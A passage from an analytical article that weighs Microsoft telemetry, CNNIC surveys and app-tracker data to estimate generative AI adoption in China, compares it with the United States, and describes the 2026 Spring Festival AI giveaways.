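Microsoft's report acknowledges that "no single metric is perfect" but calls AI User Share the strongest cross-country measure available. Misra and colleagues describe the metric as "inherently biased toward desktop platforms" and towards people who use Microsoft products, and they warn that telemetry is limited in Russia, Iran and "partly China". They suggest adding data from companies that track mobile apps and web traffic, such as Sensor Tower and Similarweb, which would help measure use of apps such as Doubao.

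Our World in Data repeats the warning about limited coverage in parts of China and adds that estimates for such places are more uncertain. Neither Microsoft's tables nor the article gives a margin of error, and the rate is less precise than its one decimal place suggests. AIport's *AI diffusion or AI visibility* contrasted Microsoft's rate with Chinese official statistics, which then put the share of the population using generative AI at about 36.5%, more than double Microsoft's figure.

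The researchers also checked their ranking against a World Bank ranking of traffic to ChatGPT and against Google searches for "ChatGPT". These checks provide little evidence that the Chinese figure is accurate, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China and the government blocks Google there.

For many other countries, the measure is more useful than these problems suggest. Unlike a survey, it does not rely on people remembering whether they used AI or knowing that a feature counts as AI. It also covers many poorer countries with few surveys. The method works best where many people own computers and the popular chatbots are on the list. South Korea is a good example, because ChatGPT is widely used there and the list also includes CLOVA X, a Korean service. The estimate for South Korea rose from 25.9% to 40.6% in about a year, a jump too large to dismiss as an artifact of the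 phone correction. Microsoft links the rise to government policy, better performance in Korean and a craze for ChatGPT images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, though these may not be the right causes.

AI User Share tends to be higher in richer countries, and Misra and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between it and GDP per person. Some of this correlation comes from the formula, which multiplies AI use by computer ownership, and people in richer countries own more computers. The United States is therefore a demanding standard for China, and countries with similar incomes are a closer comparison. Among countries with a GDP per person of $10,000 to $14,000, the rates for the first half of 2025 were 12.7% in Kazakhstan, 15.6% in Brazil, 16.7% in Mexico and 18.3% in Malaysia. China's 15.4% was ordinary for its income, even though the measure leaves out its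 most popular chatbot.

Changes over a few months are more reliable than levels when they begin on computers and involve a listed site, because any error in the phone correction cannot create a sudden jump as long as the correction stays the same. The clearest case in the Chinese data is the rise from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek's release. This rise weakens the argument that Chinese consumers need incentives to adopt AI, because DeepSeek's chatbot was free and good, and large numbers of people adopted it without any red packets.

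## Surveys in China and other countries

Microsoft's method misses people who use AI only through a phone app that is not on its list, but a survey can include them. CNNIC, which has surveyed internet use in China since 1997, puts adoption at 42.8%, more than two and a half times Microsoft's figure. Surveys also have errors, and the American figure that writers usually compare with CNNIC's comes from a different kind of survey covering a different age group.

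### How CNNIC counts users

CNNIC conducts its survey by calling random mobile numbers and landlines in homes and dormitories. To generate the mobile numbers, it takes the opening digits in use in each city or prefecture and adds four random digits. It then calls the resulting numbers in random order. It uses a similar method for landlines. Because people don't have to sign up, the survey can reach those who would never volunteer for one.

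CNNIC's survey covers residents aged six and over in all 31 provinces, regions and municipalities of mainland China. CNNIC samples each province separately and divides the interviews among its cities in proportion to their populations. It then weights the answers to match official population figures, so answers from underrepresented groups count for more.

The survey leaves out people who have no phone. CNNIC assumes, based on a study it did at the end of 2005, that a negligible number of them use the internet. That assumption has become safer since then, because 98.8% of people now have a mobile phone.

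CNNIC's adoption rate is a share of the whole population, including children under six, whom it never interviews. Leaving them out raises the rate slightly:

602 million ÷ 1.341 billion people aged six and over ≈ 44.9%

### What the margin of error leaves out

CNNIC gives a maximum error of 0.64 percentage points, at 95% confidence, for percentages such as the share of people online. Its appendix on method does not give the number of interviews, but the margin allows a rough calculation. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who say yes. It is largest when p is 50%, so:

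n ≈ (1.96 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0064)² ≈ 23,400 interviews

CNNIC's sample is more complicated than that, so the real number may well be different. The sample is clearly large, because CNNIC says its interviewees included more than 10,000 company employees.

The rise from 36.5% in June 2025 to 42.8% in December was 6.3 points, which is too large to be due to chance. With a sample of that size, the margin of error for a difference between two such surveys is about 0.9 points.

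But the margin only covers the luck of who gets called. It does not cover who picks up. CNNIC's appendix gives no response rate, and most people have little patience with calls from unknown numbers. Suppose that one third of the population used AI, and that users were one and a half times as likely as everyone else to agree to an interview. The survey would then find:

(1.5 × 33.3%) ÷ (1.5 × 33.3% + 66.7%) ≈ 42.9%

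So a true rate nearly ten points lower could produce almost exactly the published rate. Weighting by age would remove only the part of this error that age explains. The error could also go the other way, if busy young office workers use AI a lot and never answer calls from unknown numbers. The published figures don't show the direction of any error, but it could easily be several times larger than 0.64 points either way.

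The answers also depend on whether people can recognise generative AI. They may read an AI summary inside WeChat without realising what it is, or count asking a phone to set an alarm. The appendix doesn't include the question's wording, so it is hard to judge how much it helped people tell the difference.

CNNIC's breakdown by type of product offers a partial check. Among users, 86.0% used an AI app, 41.4% used an assistant built into a phone or other mobile device, and 33.7% used AI on a web page. (People could name more than one.) Suppose that everybody who did not use an app had misunderstood the question, which is surely too harsh:

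86.0% × 602 million ≈ 518 million people, or 36.9% of the population

So confusion about built-in assistants cannot bring CNNIC's rate anywhere near 16.3%.

The web-page figure amounts to about 203 million people, which isn't far from the 160 million users that Microsoft's rate implies. Microsoft's estimate, which starts from Windows computers, seems close to the number of people who use AI in a browser. This may be partly a coincidence, because Microsoft scales its count up for phones, and some of CNNIC's web users open the page on a phone. Still, it fits the suspicion that Microsoft's method missed much of the app audience.

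The count of children is another weak point in CNNIC's survey. Users aged 19 and under make up 26.4% of its total, or about 159 million people. A seven-year-old is probably hard to interview by telephone, and the appendix doesn't specify whether a parent may answer instead. If a fifth of these young users were wrongly counted, the correct national rate would be about two percentage points lower.

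Most of these errors would affect every round of the survey in much the same way, so they make the level of use uncertain but are less likely to create a rise between rounds. One possible exception is that companies have been labeling more and more products "AI", which may make people readier to say they have used it.

### Three surveys and an estimate

CNNIC's series looks like this:

| | Users | Share of the whole population | Gain over the half-year |
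|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.7% | – |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | 18.8 points |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 6.3 points |
| Mid-2026 | over 700 million | over 50% | at least 7.2 points |

TechNode's *China's generative AI user base hits 515 million, doubling in H1 2025* (2025) mistakenly described the 36.5% as a share of internet users. That share of China's internet users would have been only about 410 million people. Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*, which gives the same figures, says the number of users grew by 266 million in the first half of 2025.

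Microsoft's three-month average for China also more than doubled over roughly the same months. CNNIC's increase is so large that it would be reasonable to doubt it without this second source, but it is hard to think of an error that would produce the same surge in both CNNIC's telephone interviews and Microsoft's data on visits from computers.

The two series diverged in the second half of 2025, when CNNIC's rate rose by another 6.3 points and Microsoft's by 0.9. This is roughly what one would expect if most new users were coming in through Doubao and other phone apps.

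### Was there a new survey in 2026?

CNNIC released the mid-2026 figure on 29 September at a conference on internet infrastructure. The figure is in its *生成式人工智能应用发展报告(2026)* (2026), which covers only generative AI. The previous year, CNNIC also published a general report on the first half, *第 56 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2025), as part of its twice-yearly series.

News organisations described the basis of the new figure differently. The state broadcaster's report, 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), referred to "the latest survey data". 王's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026), a story for the state news agency, introduced the figure with 据测算 ("according to calculations"), which usually signals an estimate. Two weeks later, 人民日报's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) repeated the figure without either phrase. The preface to CNNIC's report describes the research framework but does not name a survey.

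According to CCTV News (央视新闻), 76.0% of users have AI answer questions, 47.8% use it for images or video, 37.6% for text, and 32.5% for work summaries, minutes or slides. All four percentages are identical to the figures from December 2025.

CNNIC almost certainly carried the December percentages over. If it interviewed about 23,400 people, around 10,000 of them were AI users. Even if nobody's habits had changed, a fresh sample of that size would reproduce any one of these percentages to the decimal only about one time in 16, and all four about one time in 65,000 if the four are independent. But habits had changed, because according to the same report, the number of times people used general AI assistants and AI office tools more than doubled over the year.

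It is still unclear where the 700 million came from. At least one figure in the report differs from December's: 38.7% of internet users had bought a smart device online in the past half-year, compared with 39.4% before. CNNIC therefore seems to have had some newer survey answers. It may have counted AI users in the same survey and reused the old breakdown of what they do.

There is also a way to get the headline without interviewing anybody. The number of users grew by 16.9% in the second half of 2025, from 515 million to 602 million. Growth at the same rate for another six months gives:

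602 million × 1.169 ≈ 704 million people, or 50.1% of the population

This closely matches "over 700 million" and "over 50%". The match isn't proof, since a real survey that found 710 million users would have led to the same headline. But CNNIC gave its December result as 602 million and 42.8%, so it is a little odd to follow that with two round numbers and the word "calculations".

Official reports can mix results from different dates. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2025年）* (2026), an annual report on the digital economy, states that 457 million people used AI to answer questions at the end of 2025, which agrees with CNNIC's December survey. It also puts the share of users under 40 at 74.6%, but that was the figure for June 2025. By December, the share had fallen to 69.7%.

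Not everyone adopted the new total. On 4 November, five weeks after CNNIC's announcement, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超6亿人 日均词元调用量达140万亿* (欧阳, 2026) covered another official report, released at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, whose headline figure was still "over 600 million". That report probably used the December survey, either because it was already written or because a measured figure seemed preferable to an estimated one.

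The origin of the 700 million figure matters a good deal for Billman's argument because the first half of 2026 includes the Spring Festival giveaways. If the figure is a projection from 2025, it is not evidence of whether the giveaways worked. If it comes from a survey, it may include people whose only use of AI in those six months was to order a free milk tea through Qwen in February.

### Where the pace would lead by the end of 2027

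If the State Council's 70% meant a share of people who use generative AI, which is only one of its possible meanings, then China would have three half-years left from the middle of 2026. At 7 points per half-year:

50% + (3 × 7) = 71%

That would narrowly meet the target. If adoption instead kept rising by 6.3 points every six months, as it did in the second half of 2025, it would reach 68.9% and miss the target. Meeting it would require about 6.7 points, or some 94 million new users, every six months, compared with the 87 million China added in the second half of 2025.

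On a straight-line projection, it is too close to call whether China will meet its target, and that alone weakens the claim that China is far from it. In February 2026 the rate was 42.8%, 27 points below the target. A year earlier it had been 17.7%, 52 points below, so the gap had narrowed by nearly half in twelve months.

A straight-line projection probably overestimates adoption, however. The target of 70% of the population is about 983 million people. CNNIC counted 937 million online shoppers and 1.017 billion online payment users in December 2025, so AI would have to become more common than online shopping within eighteen months. Even if every internet user under 40 used AI, the target would still require about 427 million users aged 40 and over, compared with roughly 182 million in December.

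AI seems to be replacing older habits, which would help adoption. The number of people using search engines fell by about 96 million during 2025, to 782 million. CNNIC attributes part of the decline to AI products that answer questions directly. But people who switch from a search engine to Doubao were already comfortable looking things up online, and may have been among the easier people to win over.

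The 7-point rise is also not reliable evidence of momentum, because CNNIC may have calculated the mid-2026 figure by extending 2025's growth. If so, using it to forecast 2027 would extend the same growth again. The last increase that certainly came from interviews was 6.3 points, and a forecast at that pace falls short of the target.

If the 70% counts organisations instead, the relevant surveys are of companies, and they are harder to reconcile. CNNIC repeats a finding by the market research firm IDC that the share of Chinese industrial companies using large AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026), a newsletter issue from China Innovation Watch, treats this as the real story of Chinese adoption, though it concedes that a nearly fivefold rise in a year "warrants scrutiny". The rise does need scrutiny, because CNNIC's report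 of September 2026, according to 央视新闻, put the use of AI technology of any kind among larger manufacturers at just over 30%. The groups of companies are not quite the same, but one would expect this figure to be higher than IDC's, since it covers all AI and is a year more recent.

### The American 54.6%

China Innovation Watch also compares CNNIC's 42.8% with a US rate of 54.6% and concludes that China is "behind on penetration, not ahead". It attributes the US figure to a November 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

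The bank appears to have published the figure in November. It almost certainly comes from the survey that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming carried out in August 2025. They ask Americans aged 18 to 64, in an online survey, whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job, and count anyone who says yes to either as a user.

The two rates therefore differ in three ways unrelated to how much people use AI. CNNIC's rate covers all ages, while the American one covers working-age adults. CNNIC's is also four months newer. Finally, CNNIC asks about use in the past half-year, while the American survey asks about current use without specifying a period.

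Age groups are the easiest difference to adjust for. CNNIC's tables imply about 412 million AI users and 747 million internet users aged 20 to 59. Its other figures suggest that 90% to 94% of people aged 6 to 59 are online. If the same share of people aged 20 to 59 are online, there are 795 to 830 million people in that age group, and 50% to 52% of them use AI.

CNNIC's national rate rose from 36.5% in June to 42.8% in December. If the increase was steady, the rate was about 38.6% in August, roughly nine tenths of the December rate. The table applies the same reduction to the rate for adults to align the dates approximately.

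| China's figure | China | United States, ages 18 to 64, August 2025 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, December 2025, as published | 42.8% | 54.6% | 12 points |
| All ages, adjusted to August 2025 | 39% | 54.6% | 16 points |
| Ages 20 to 59, December 2025 | 50–52% | 54.6% | 3–5 points |
| Ages 20 to 59, adjusted to August 2025 | 45–47% | 54.6% | 8–10 points |

Leaving out children under six and people in their eighties narrows the gap, because those groups lower China's rate. Comparing the two countries in the same month widens it again, because China was adding users quickly. With both corrections, about two thirds to four fifths of the published gap remains.

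The age ranges still don't match exactly. Adding Chinese people aged 18 and 19 would raise China's rate, and adding those aged 60 to 64 would lower it. The older group covers five birth years and the younger only two, so adding both would probably lower the rate by one or two percentage points.

There is no good way to correct for the difference in wording. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in the spring might tell the American researchers that they don't use it, but CNNIC would count them as a user. Someone who last opened it a year ago might still tell the Americans that they use it, but CNNIC would not count them. It's not obvious which case is more common.

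The surveys also differ in whom they reach. An online survey includes only people who are online, while CNNIC's interviewers also call people who are not. Weighting an online sample by age, sex and education cannot make up for the absence of offline people. Few working-age Americans are offline, so this should not distort the American figure much. As a limiting case, the American figure can be compared with the rate among Chinese internet users only. For those aged 20 to 59, that rate was about 55% in December, or 50% adjusted to August, which leaves a gap of about five points.

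The surveys support a milder version of Billman's comparison with the United States. In August 2025, American adults were probably five to ten points ahead of Chinese adults.

Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025 also show a 12-point gap, but they don't confirm the published survey gap. They put AI use at 28.3% in the United States and 16.3% in China, which makes Americans 1.7 times as likely to use AI as people in China. On the aligned survey figures, Americans are about 1.2 times as likely.

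Comparing the two methods within each country is more revealing. In the United States, the survey rate is 1.9 times Microsoft's rate. Surveys evidently produce higher figures than device data even where Microsoft tracks the popular chatbots, perhaps because a survey catches occasional use that a monthly count of computers does not. If that were the whole explanation, China's survey rate should be about:

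1.9 × 16.3% ≈ 31%

CNNIC's rate for adults is about 50%. Roughly 15 points of the gap between Microsoft's and CNNIC's figures may therefore be due to the general difference between the methods, and the remaining 19 or so to something specific to China. The missing apps are the obvious explanation, although an overestimate in CNNIC's survey would have the same effect.

The surveys also differ from Microsoft's figures, which show the United States' lead over China growing. The American survey rate rose by about 10 percentage points in a year, according to China Innovation Watch, while CNNIC's rate for China rose by 25 points during 2025. If the American rate continued to rise by 10 points a year, it would have been about 63% by the middle of 2026. If the rate for Chinese adults rose in step with CNNIC's national estimate, it would have been between 58% and 61%. Both results are projections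 and deserve little weight, but they make it doubtful that the gap was growing.

These figures are consistent with Fortune's heading, which called China a world leader in adoption, if that means the number of users. China has 602 million users, more than the population of the United States. Its adoption rate of 42.8% is also not low by the standards of earlier technologies. Three years after their mass-market launches, the personal computer had reached 19.7% adoption and the internet 30.1%, according to China Innovation Watch. AI adoption in China passed both levels within two years of Doubao's release.

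The newsletter is less convincing when it argues that people in both countries use AI in nearly identical ways. It compares CNNIC's finding that 76% of users ask AI questions with OpenAI's finding that 49% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for information or advice. CNNIC's figure is a share of people, who could name several purposes, while OpenAI's is a share of conversations, each assigned to one category. CNNIC's percentages add up to 265%, so the average user named between two and three purposes. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week and uses it all day to write reports would count in CNNIC's 76% but add very little to OpenAI's 49%. ChatGPT's users are also spread around the world, so OpenAI's analysis doesn't describe Americans in particular.

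### Why online panels put China higher

One way to test whether China is behind "other major markets" is to ask the same survey question in many countries at once. Companies and universities run such surveys, and they often report far higher use in China than CNNIC does, sometimes with China ahead of richer countries. But most rely on online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small reward.

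In China these people tend to be younger, better educated and more urban than the population. According to CNNIC, about 43% of the whole population used generative AI in December 2025, compared with about 55% of internet users aged 20 to 59 and about 74% of those aged 20 to 39. A panel made up only of internet users aged 20 to 39 would therefore produce a rate more than 30 points above CNNIC's headline figure, even if everybody gave the same answers to both surveys.

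Internet use is 85.1% in China's towns and cities and 69.5% in the countryside, so a panel that recruits in large cities also leaves out many of the people least likely to use AI. People who answer questionnaires on their phones for small payments are unusually comfortable with apps, and weighting by age and sex does not correct for that.

Online panels distort results much more in some countries than in others. Where nearly everyone is online, a panel can be fairly representative of the population. In China, one person in five is offline by CNNIC's headline count, and the panel cannot include them. A ranking of countries by panel results can therefore put China above a country where a larger share of people use AI. India would gain even more, because a smaller share of its people are online.

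Many of these surveys also ask about "AI" rather than generative AI, or about any past use rather than recent use. In China, where people pay by face scan and use map apps to plan their route to work, a person could truthfully report having used AI without ever having opened a chatbot.

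## Records of app use

Software logs app use as it happens, so these records don't depend on people's memories as surveys do. Most published figures for Chinese AI apps come from QuestMobile, a Beijing company that sells data about phone use. CNNIC uses QuestMobile's figures for the time people spend in AI apps.

### How trackers and companies count

Trackers report monthly and daily active users, and the daily figure is usually an average. They also report time spent, which is the total time people have the app open divided by the number of active users.

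No tracker has data from every phone, so each has to estimate total use from a panel. QuestMobile's *Company Profile* gives no sample size or method of collection. It lists Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance as customers, so QuestMobile is ranking the apps of companies that pay it. But those companies know their actual user numbers and would notice if the estimates for their own apps were far off.

A rival, Analysys, discloses more about its method, which *Analysys Qianfan* describes in Datarade's directory of data sellers. Analysys collects data from Android phones through code that developers have built into about 30,000 apps. For iPhones, it uses data from China's three big telecom carriers. Its panel had 610 million monthly active users in November 2020. Analysys weights the panel by age, sex, region and type of phone, and adjusts it every quarter to match handset shipments.

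The weights matter a great deal. Suppose that 80% of a panel is under 40, but only half of all phone users are, and that 25% of the younger group and 5% of the older group open a certain app each month:

Unweighted: (80% × 25%) + (20% × 5%) = 21%

Weighted: (50% × 25%) + (50% × 5%) = 15%

Among China's 1.28 billion internet users, the difference is 77 million people. A panel of hundreds of millions makes chance errors tiny, but it does not correct this kind of error.

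The 1.28 billion is QuestMobile's total for China in March 2026, according to China Innovation Watch (2026). CNNIC's total for December 2025 was 12% lower, at 1.125 billion. If QuestMobile's total is too high and the excess is spread evenly across apps, its figure for each app is too high by a similar proportion.

Another tracker, iResearch, counts devices instead of people, and found 1.462 billion in early 2026, more than China's population. Device counts tend to run high because someone with a phone and a tablet is counted twice. But that cannot be the only difference between trackers, because iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) puts Doubao and Qwen about 15% above QuestMobile's counts for the following month and DeepSeek 22% below. It seems wise to treat any tracker's figure for a single app as uncertain by about a fifth.

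Device counts can also miss people who use someone else's phone. In iResearch's profile of AI app users, people aged 18 to 60 make up about 95% of the total, leaving 5% for everyone younger or older. In CNNIC's survey, people aged 19 and under are 26.4% of users. The difference may arise because many children do their homework with Doubao on a parent's phone, where a tracker would record only the parent, or because CNNIC counted too many children.

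Companies that announce their own figures can use server logs of every visit instead of a panel, but they choose what to count. Alibaba Cloud offers app makers separate measures for devices and accounts. A student who logs in to one account on a phone and a laptop counts as two devices but one account. The account count can also be the higher one, because people who share a tablet may log in separately.

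Companies also decide what counts as using their product. Baidu's Ernie reportedly had over 200 million monthly users even before the holiday, which would put it ahead of Doubao. Pekingnology (2026) explains that these users clicked the Ernie button inside Baidu's search app, so they were already Baidu users. The number may well be accurate, but it is not comparable to the number of people who open a separate chatbot app.

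### The position before the holiday

The table shows the closest available figures for the autumn of 2025. The American companies' figures are worldwide, and ChatGPT's is weekly, so its monthly figure would be higher.

| App | Users | Period | Area covered | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 172 million monthly | September 2025 | China | QuestMobile |
| DeepSeek | 145 million monthly | September 2025 | China | QuestMobile |
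| Yuanbao | about 33 million monthly | September 2025 | China | QuestMobile |
| Qwen | over 30 million monthly | after the November 2025 relaunch | not stated, probably mostly China | not stated |
| Gemini | over 650 million monthly | October 2025 | worldwide | Google |
| ChatGPT | 800 million weekly | October 2025 | worldwide | OpenAI |

The September figures for the Chinese apps appeared on the news site Parameter. The figure for Qwen comes from an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *China's AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026). Qwen was still a small app by daily use, with about 7 million people opening it each day just before Alibaba began giving away drinks in February.

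Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app* reported that Doubao had 157 million monthly users in August, 6.6% more than in July, while DeepSeek was losing users. By December, Doubao had 155 million weekly users, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek, according to KrASIA's *Doubao tops China's AI app rankings* (2025). Pekingnology's figure of 170 million monthly users looks like the September count rounded down, so if Doubao kept growing in the autumn, fewer than nine in ten of its monthly users were opening it every week in December.

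Many people used more than one app. The September user counts for Doubao, DeepSeek and Yuanbao add up to 350 million, but QuestMobile counted only 287 million users of all native AI apps (apps built around an AI assistant). Adding up the three counts therefore overstates the number of people using them by at least 63 million.

The total for native apps was also growing more slowly than Doubao. TechNode's (2026) growth rate for the year to May 2026 implies about 269 million users in May 2025, so the total rose by only 7% in the four months to September. Doubao grew by almost as much in August alone. Many of Doubao's new users had probably been using another AI app, such as DeepSeek, and so did not add to national adoption.

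### AI inside other apps

Far more people used AI inside apps that they already had. QuestMobile counted 706 million of them in September 2025, and 729 million users of mobile AI of any kind. At least 264 million people must therefore have used both a native app and AI inside another app:

287 million + 706 million − 729 million = 264 million

Baidu's AI search had 347 million users, followed by AI features in Douyin with 215 million and in WeChat with 166 million, according to Parameter. These three figures alone add up to more than 706 million, so some people also use more than one of these services.

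Whether to include built-in AI makes an enormous difference to the adoption rate:

Native apps only: 287 million ÷ 1.404 billion people ≈ 20%

Any mobile AI: 729 million ÷ 1.404 billion people ≈ 52%

CNNIC's 42.8% is between the two, and Microsoft's 16.3% is below both. The 20% is a conservative figure because it covers one month rather than the six months CNNIC's covers.

Much of the use of AI built into other apps may be accidental. In CNNIC's survey, 22.8% of AI users, or about 137 million people, said they used AI plug-ins inside other mobile apps. QuestMobile's count is five times as high. Some people surely forgot they had used these features, and others may never have known they were using AI. Baidu puts AI summaries on its results page, so someone searching for a bus timetable may get a summary without asking for it. Since September 2025, WeChat has let the owners of public accounts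 use AI to answer readers' private messages, so a reader who writes to a restaurant may not realise that a chatbot is replying.

The Wire China's warning about inflated user numbers is therefore justified for built-in AI, but it applies much less to native apps, because people rarely open Doubao without meaning to use AI. The native total is also another reason to think that Microsoft's estimate of about 160 million users is too low. Even after a 12% cut, in case QuestMobile's total for internet users is too high, and a further cut to leave only people aged 20 to 59, about 173 million remain:

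287 million × 0.88 × 68.5% ≈ 173 million people

That is still more than Microsoft's estimate, which covers a wider age range. (The 68.5% is CNNIC's figure, since QuestMobile's native total has no published age breakdown to match.)

App records also miss people who use AI only on a computer, which makes their user counts too low, especially for some companies. In April 2026, iResearch ranked DeepSeek second for web use and Qwen fifth. iResearch suggests that DeepSeek attracts programmers and researchers, who tend to work at a computer, while people use Qwen for shopping on their phones.

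The records also leave out open models that other organisations run. DeepSeek's model powers a digital guide at more than 40,000 tourist service points in Hangzhou, according to CNNIC, but people who use the guide are not counted as users of the DeepSeek app. Yuanbao's daily users rose tenfold after Tencent added DeepSeek's model to the app, Caixin Global noted. Trackers count those people as Yuanbao users, even when DeepSeek's model answers their questions.

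App counts therefore understate how many people use DeepSeek's model, perhaps by a lot. They understate national adoption by less, because someone who asks the guide in Hangzhou for directions may already be counted as a Doubao user.

### Four and a half minutes a day

People who used native AI apps in December 2025 spent an average of 143.2 minutes in them that month, according to the QuestMobile data in CNNIC's report. The average was 34.7 minutes for AI features inside other apps, up 69.6% from a year earlier, and 5.7 minutes for phone makers' assistants. That is about four and a half minutes a day for native apps, just over a minute for in-app features and 11 seconds for phone assistants.

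Time spent helps to show how much use each user count represents. In September, built-in AI had more than twice as many users as native apps, but its average user spent only a quarter as long with it as the average native-app user did. That average is consistent with reading about one AI summary a day.

CNNIC does not give the total time people spent in AI apps, but its growth figures are enough to work it out. Apps that generate content with AI gained 510 million hours between December 2024 and December 2025, an increase of 176.7%. Short-video apps gained 9.43 billion hours, or 14.1%. Dividing each gain by its growth rate gives the starting level:

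AI apps: 0.51 billion ÷ 1.767 ≈ 0.29 billion hours, rising to about 0.8 billion

Short video: 9.43 billion ÷ 0.141 ≈ 66.9 billion hours, rising to about 76.3 billion

People in China therefore spent about 1% as much time in AI apps as they did watching short videos. AI had the fastest growth of any category but ranked eighth in hours gained, behind payment apps and online reading. Short video gained 18 times as many hours as AI.

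The 0.8 billion hours also allow a rough estimate of how many people used native apps in December, if CNNIC's category covers the same apps:

0.8 billion hours × 60 ÷ 143.2 minutes ≈ 335 million people

That would be about 24% of the population, up from 20% in September. It seems plausible, since Alibaba relaunched Qwen in between.

The category probably excludes AI features inside other apps. If 706 million people spent 34.7 minutes each on those, they would add about 0.4 billion hours and bring AI to roughly 1.6% of the time spent on short video. (This combines September's users with December's minutes, so it is only approximate.)

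The total hours are less certain than the ratio. QuestMobile puts time online at 192.2 hours per user in March 2026, or about 6.2 hours a day, while people in CNNIC's December survey reported 32.5 hours a week, or 4.6 a day. Trackers may count apps that people have left open, or people may underestimate how long they spend on their phones. If the error is similar for AI and video, it largely cancels out in the 1% ratio.

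The low share gives some support to Billman's view that AI has yet to enter many people's daily lives. But time spent is a poor measure of usefulness. A chatbot that answers a question in thirty seconds records less use than one that takes ten minutes, whereas people often watch videos to pass the time. According to TechNode, by mid-2026 the average user of native apps was opening them 92.7 times a month for a total of 183 minutes, or about two minutes each time. Opening them about three times a day seems like a habit, though a few heavy users could be raising the average.

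The 1% also doesn't show whether China is behind the United States. That would require the same calculation for Americans, who watch a lot of video too.

### Fewer users than the American apps?

The Wire China claims that China's top AI models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, which is correct for worldwide totals. ChatGPT had about five times as many weekly users as Doubao in late 2025, and Gemini had nearly four times as many monthly users. Any plausible error in QuestMobile's figures would be too small to close these gaps.

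But worldwide totals are not adoption rates, and ChatGPT and Doubao barely compete for the same people. Doubao's users are nearly all in mainland China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. ByteDance has a separate chatbot for other countries, Cici, which the research firm 非凡産研 (2025) lists separately from Doubao in its rankings. Dividing each app's weekly users by the population of its own market gives:

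ChatGPT: 800 million ÷ 6.8 billion people outside mainland China ≈ 12%

Doubao: 155 million ÷ 1.404 billion people in mainland China ≈ 11%

Relative to the size of their markets, Doubao and ChatGPT are almost level. The comparison is uneven because ChatGPT's market includes many poor countries where few people are online, and some where OpenAI does not offer it. Even so, Doubao appears weaker mostly because its market is smaller.

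Comparing China with the United States alone reverses the claim, at least for the number of users. The American survey rate of 54.6% for August 2025 implies about 113 million generative AI users among the roughly 207 million Americans aged 18 to 64. Adding every American aged 13 to 17 and one in eight aged 65 or over would bring the total to about 142 million. Doubao had 157 million monthly users in China that August, probably more than all AI products together had in the United States.

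Population explains that result too. Doubao's 172 million monthly users in September were about 12% of China's population, and the same share of the American population would be about 42 million people. ChatGPT almost certainly had more American users than that, so Americans were probably more likely to use their country's leading app than people in China were to use theirs. However, one app's share is a poor measure of AI use across a whole country, especially in China, where DeepSeek had nearly as many monthly users as Doubao that September.

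## The holiday subsidies and what remained after them

If Billman is right that Chinese consumers needed a push, the February giveaways should have turned people who had never used AI into regular users. But the giveaways are a poor test of that claim. Four companies ran campaigns at once, some of them released new models in the same weeks, and ByteDance's chatbot featured in the country's biggest television programme. Every province had coupons, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without them.

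### Budgets and offers

| Company and app | Announced budget | Dates | How people got the money or prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen | 3 billion yuan | 6 to 17 February | Ordering drinks, groceries or tickets through the chatbot |
| Tencent, Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 1 to 17 February | Lucky draws, with extra entries for giving the chatbot tasks |
| Baidu, Ernie | 500 million yuan | 26 January to 12 March | Using AI features inside Baidu's app |
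| ByteDance, Doubao | no comparable figure | 16 February | Prize draws during the Spring Festival Gala |

Tencent's red packets held up to about 10,000 yuan. To earn more draws, users could ask Yuanbao to debunk a health rumour from an older relative or estimate the calories in a New Year feast, Pekingnology reported. The offer spread through WeChat groups so fast that WeChat, which Tencent also owns, stopped the links from opening. Yuanbao's team then switched to passwords that people could paste into a chat.

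ByteDance instead paid to promote Doubao through the Spring Festival gala, the state broadcaster's Lunar New Year's Eve show, which had an average audience of about 325 million at any one moment in 2026. Doubao was the gala's "AI partner", and the hosts invited viewers to open the app, make festive avatars and enter draws for cash, robots and drones.

The three published budgets add up to 4.5 billion yuan. *Weekly China Insight* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Kreab, gave the same total for all four companies, so its figure evidently leaves out ByteDance. Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026) reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that the top apps spent over $1.1 billion, or about 7.6 billion yuan. The difference may be ByteDance's spending, advertising, and the cash that Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group gave new users of its health app, Afu.

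The Star put the subsidies at "tens of billions of yuan", although the budgets in the same article add up to 4.5 billion. This is probably a translation error. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million (亿), so Alibaba's 3 billion yuan is 30亿, and 数十亿, literally "several tens of 亿", means billions. Reading 亿 as a billion makes a sum ten times too large. Kreab made this mistake with Alibaba's campaign, calling it "RMB 30 billion" under a headline with the correct total of 4.5 billion.

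### From coupon to milk tea

From 6 February, anyone who updated the Qwen app received a coupon for 25 yuan (about $3.60), valid at more than 300,000 tea and coffee shops but only for orders placed in Qwen's chat box. A customer told the chatbot, "I want to order a milk tea", picked one of the drinks it suggested from nearby shops, and said how they wanted it made. Customers paid as little as 0.01 yuan, and for users of Alipay, Ant's payment app, Qwen already had the delivery address and could take payment with one tap.

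Inviting a friend earned both people another coupon, up to a limit of 21 per person. If Alibaba had spent its whole budget on these coupons, it could have paid for:

3 billion yuan ÷ 25 yuan = 120 million coupons

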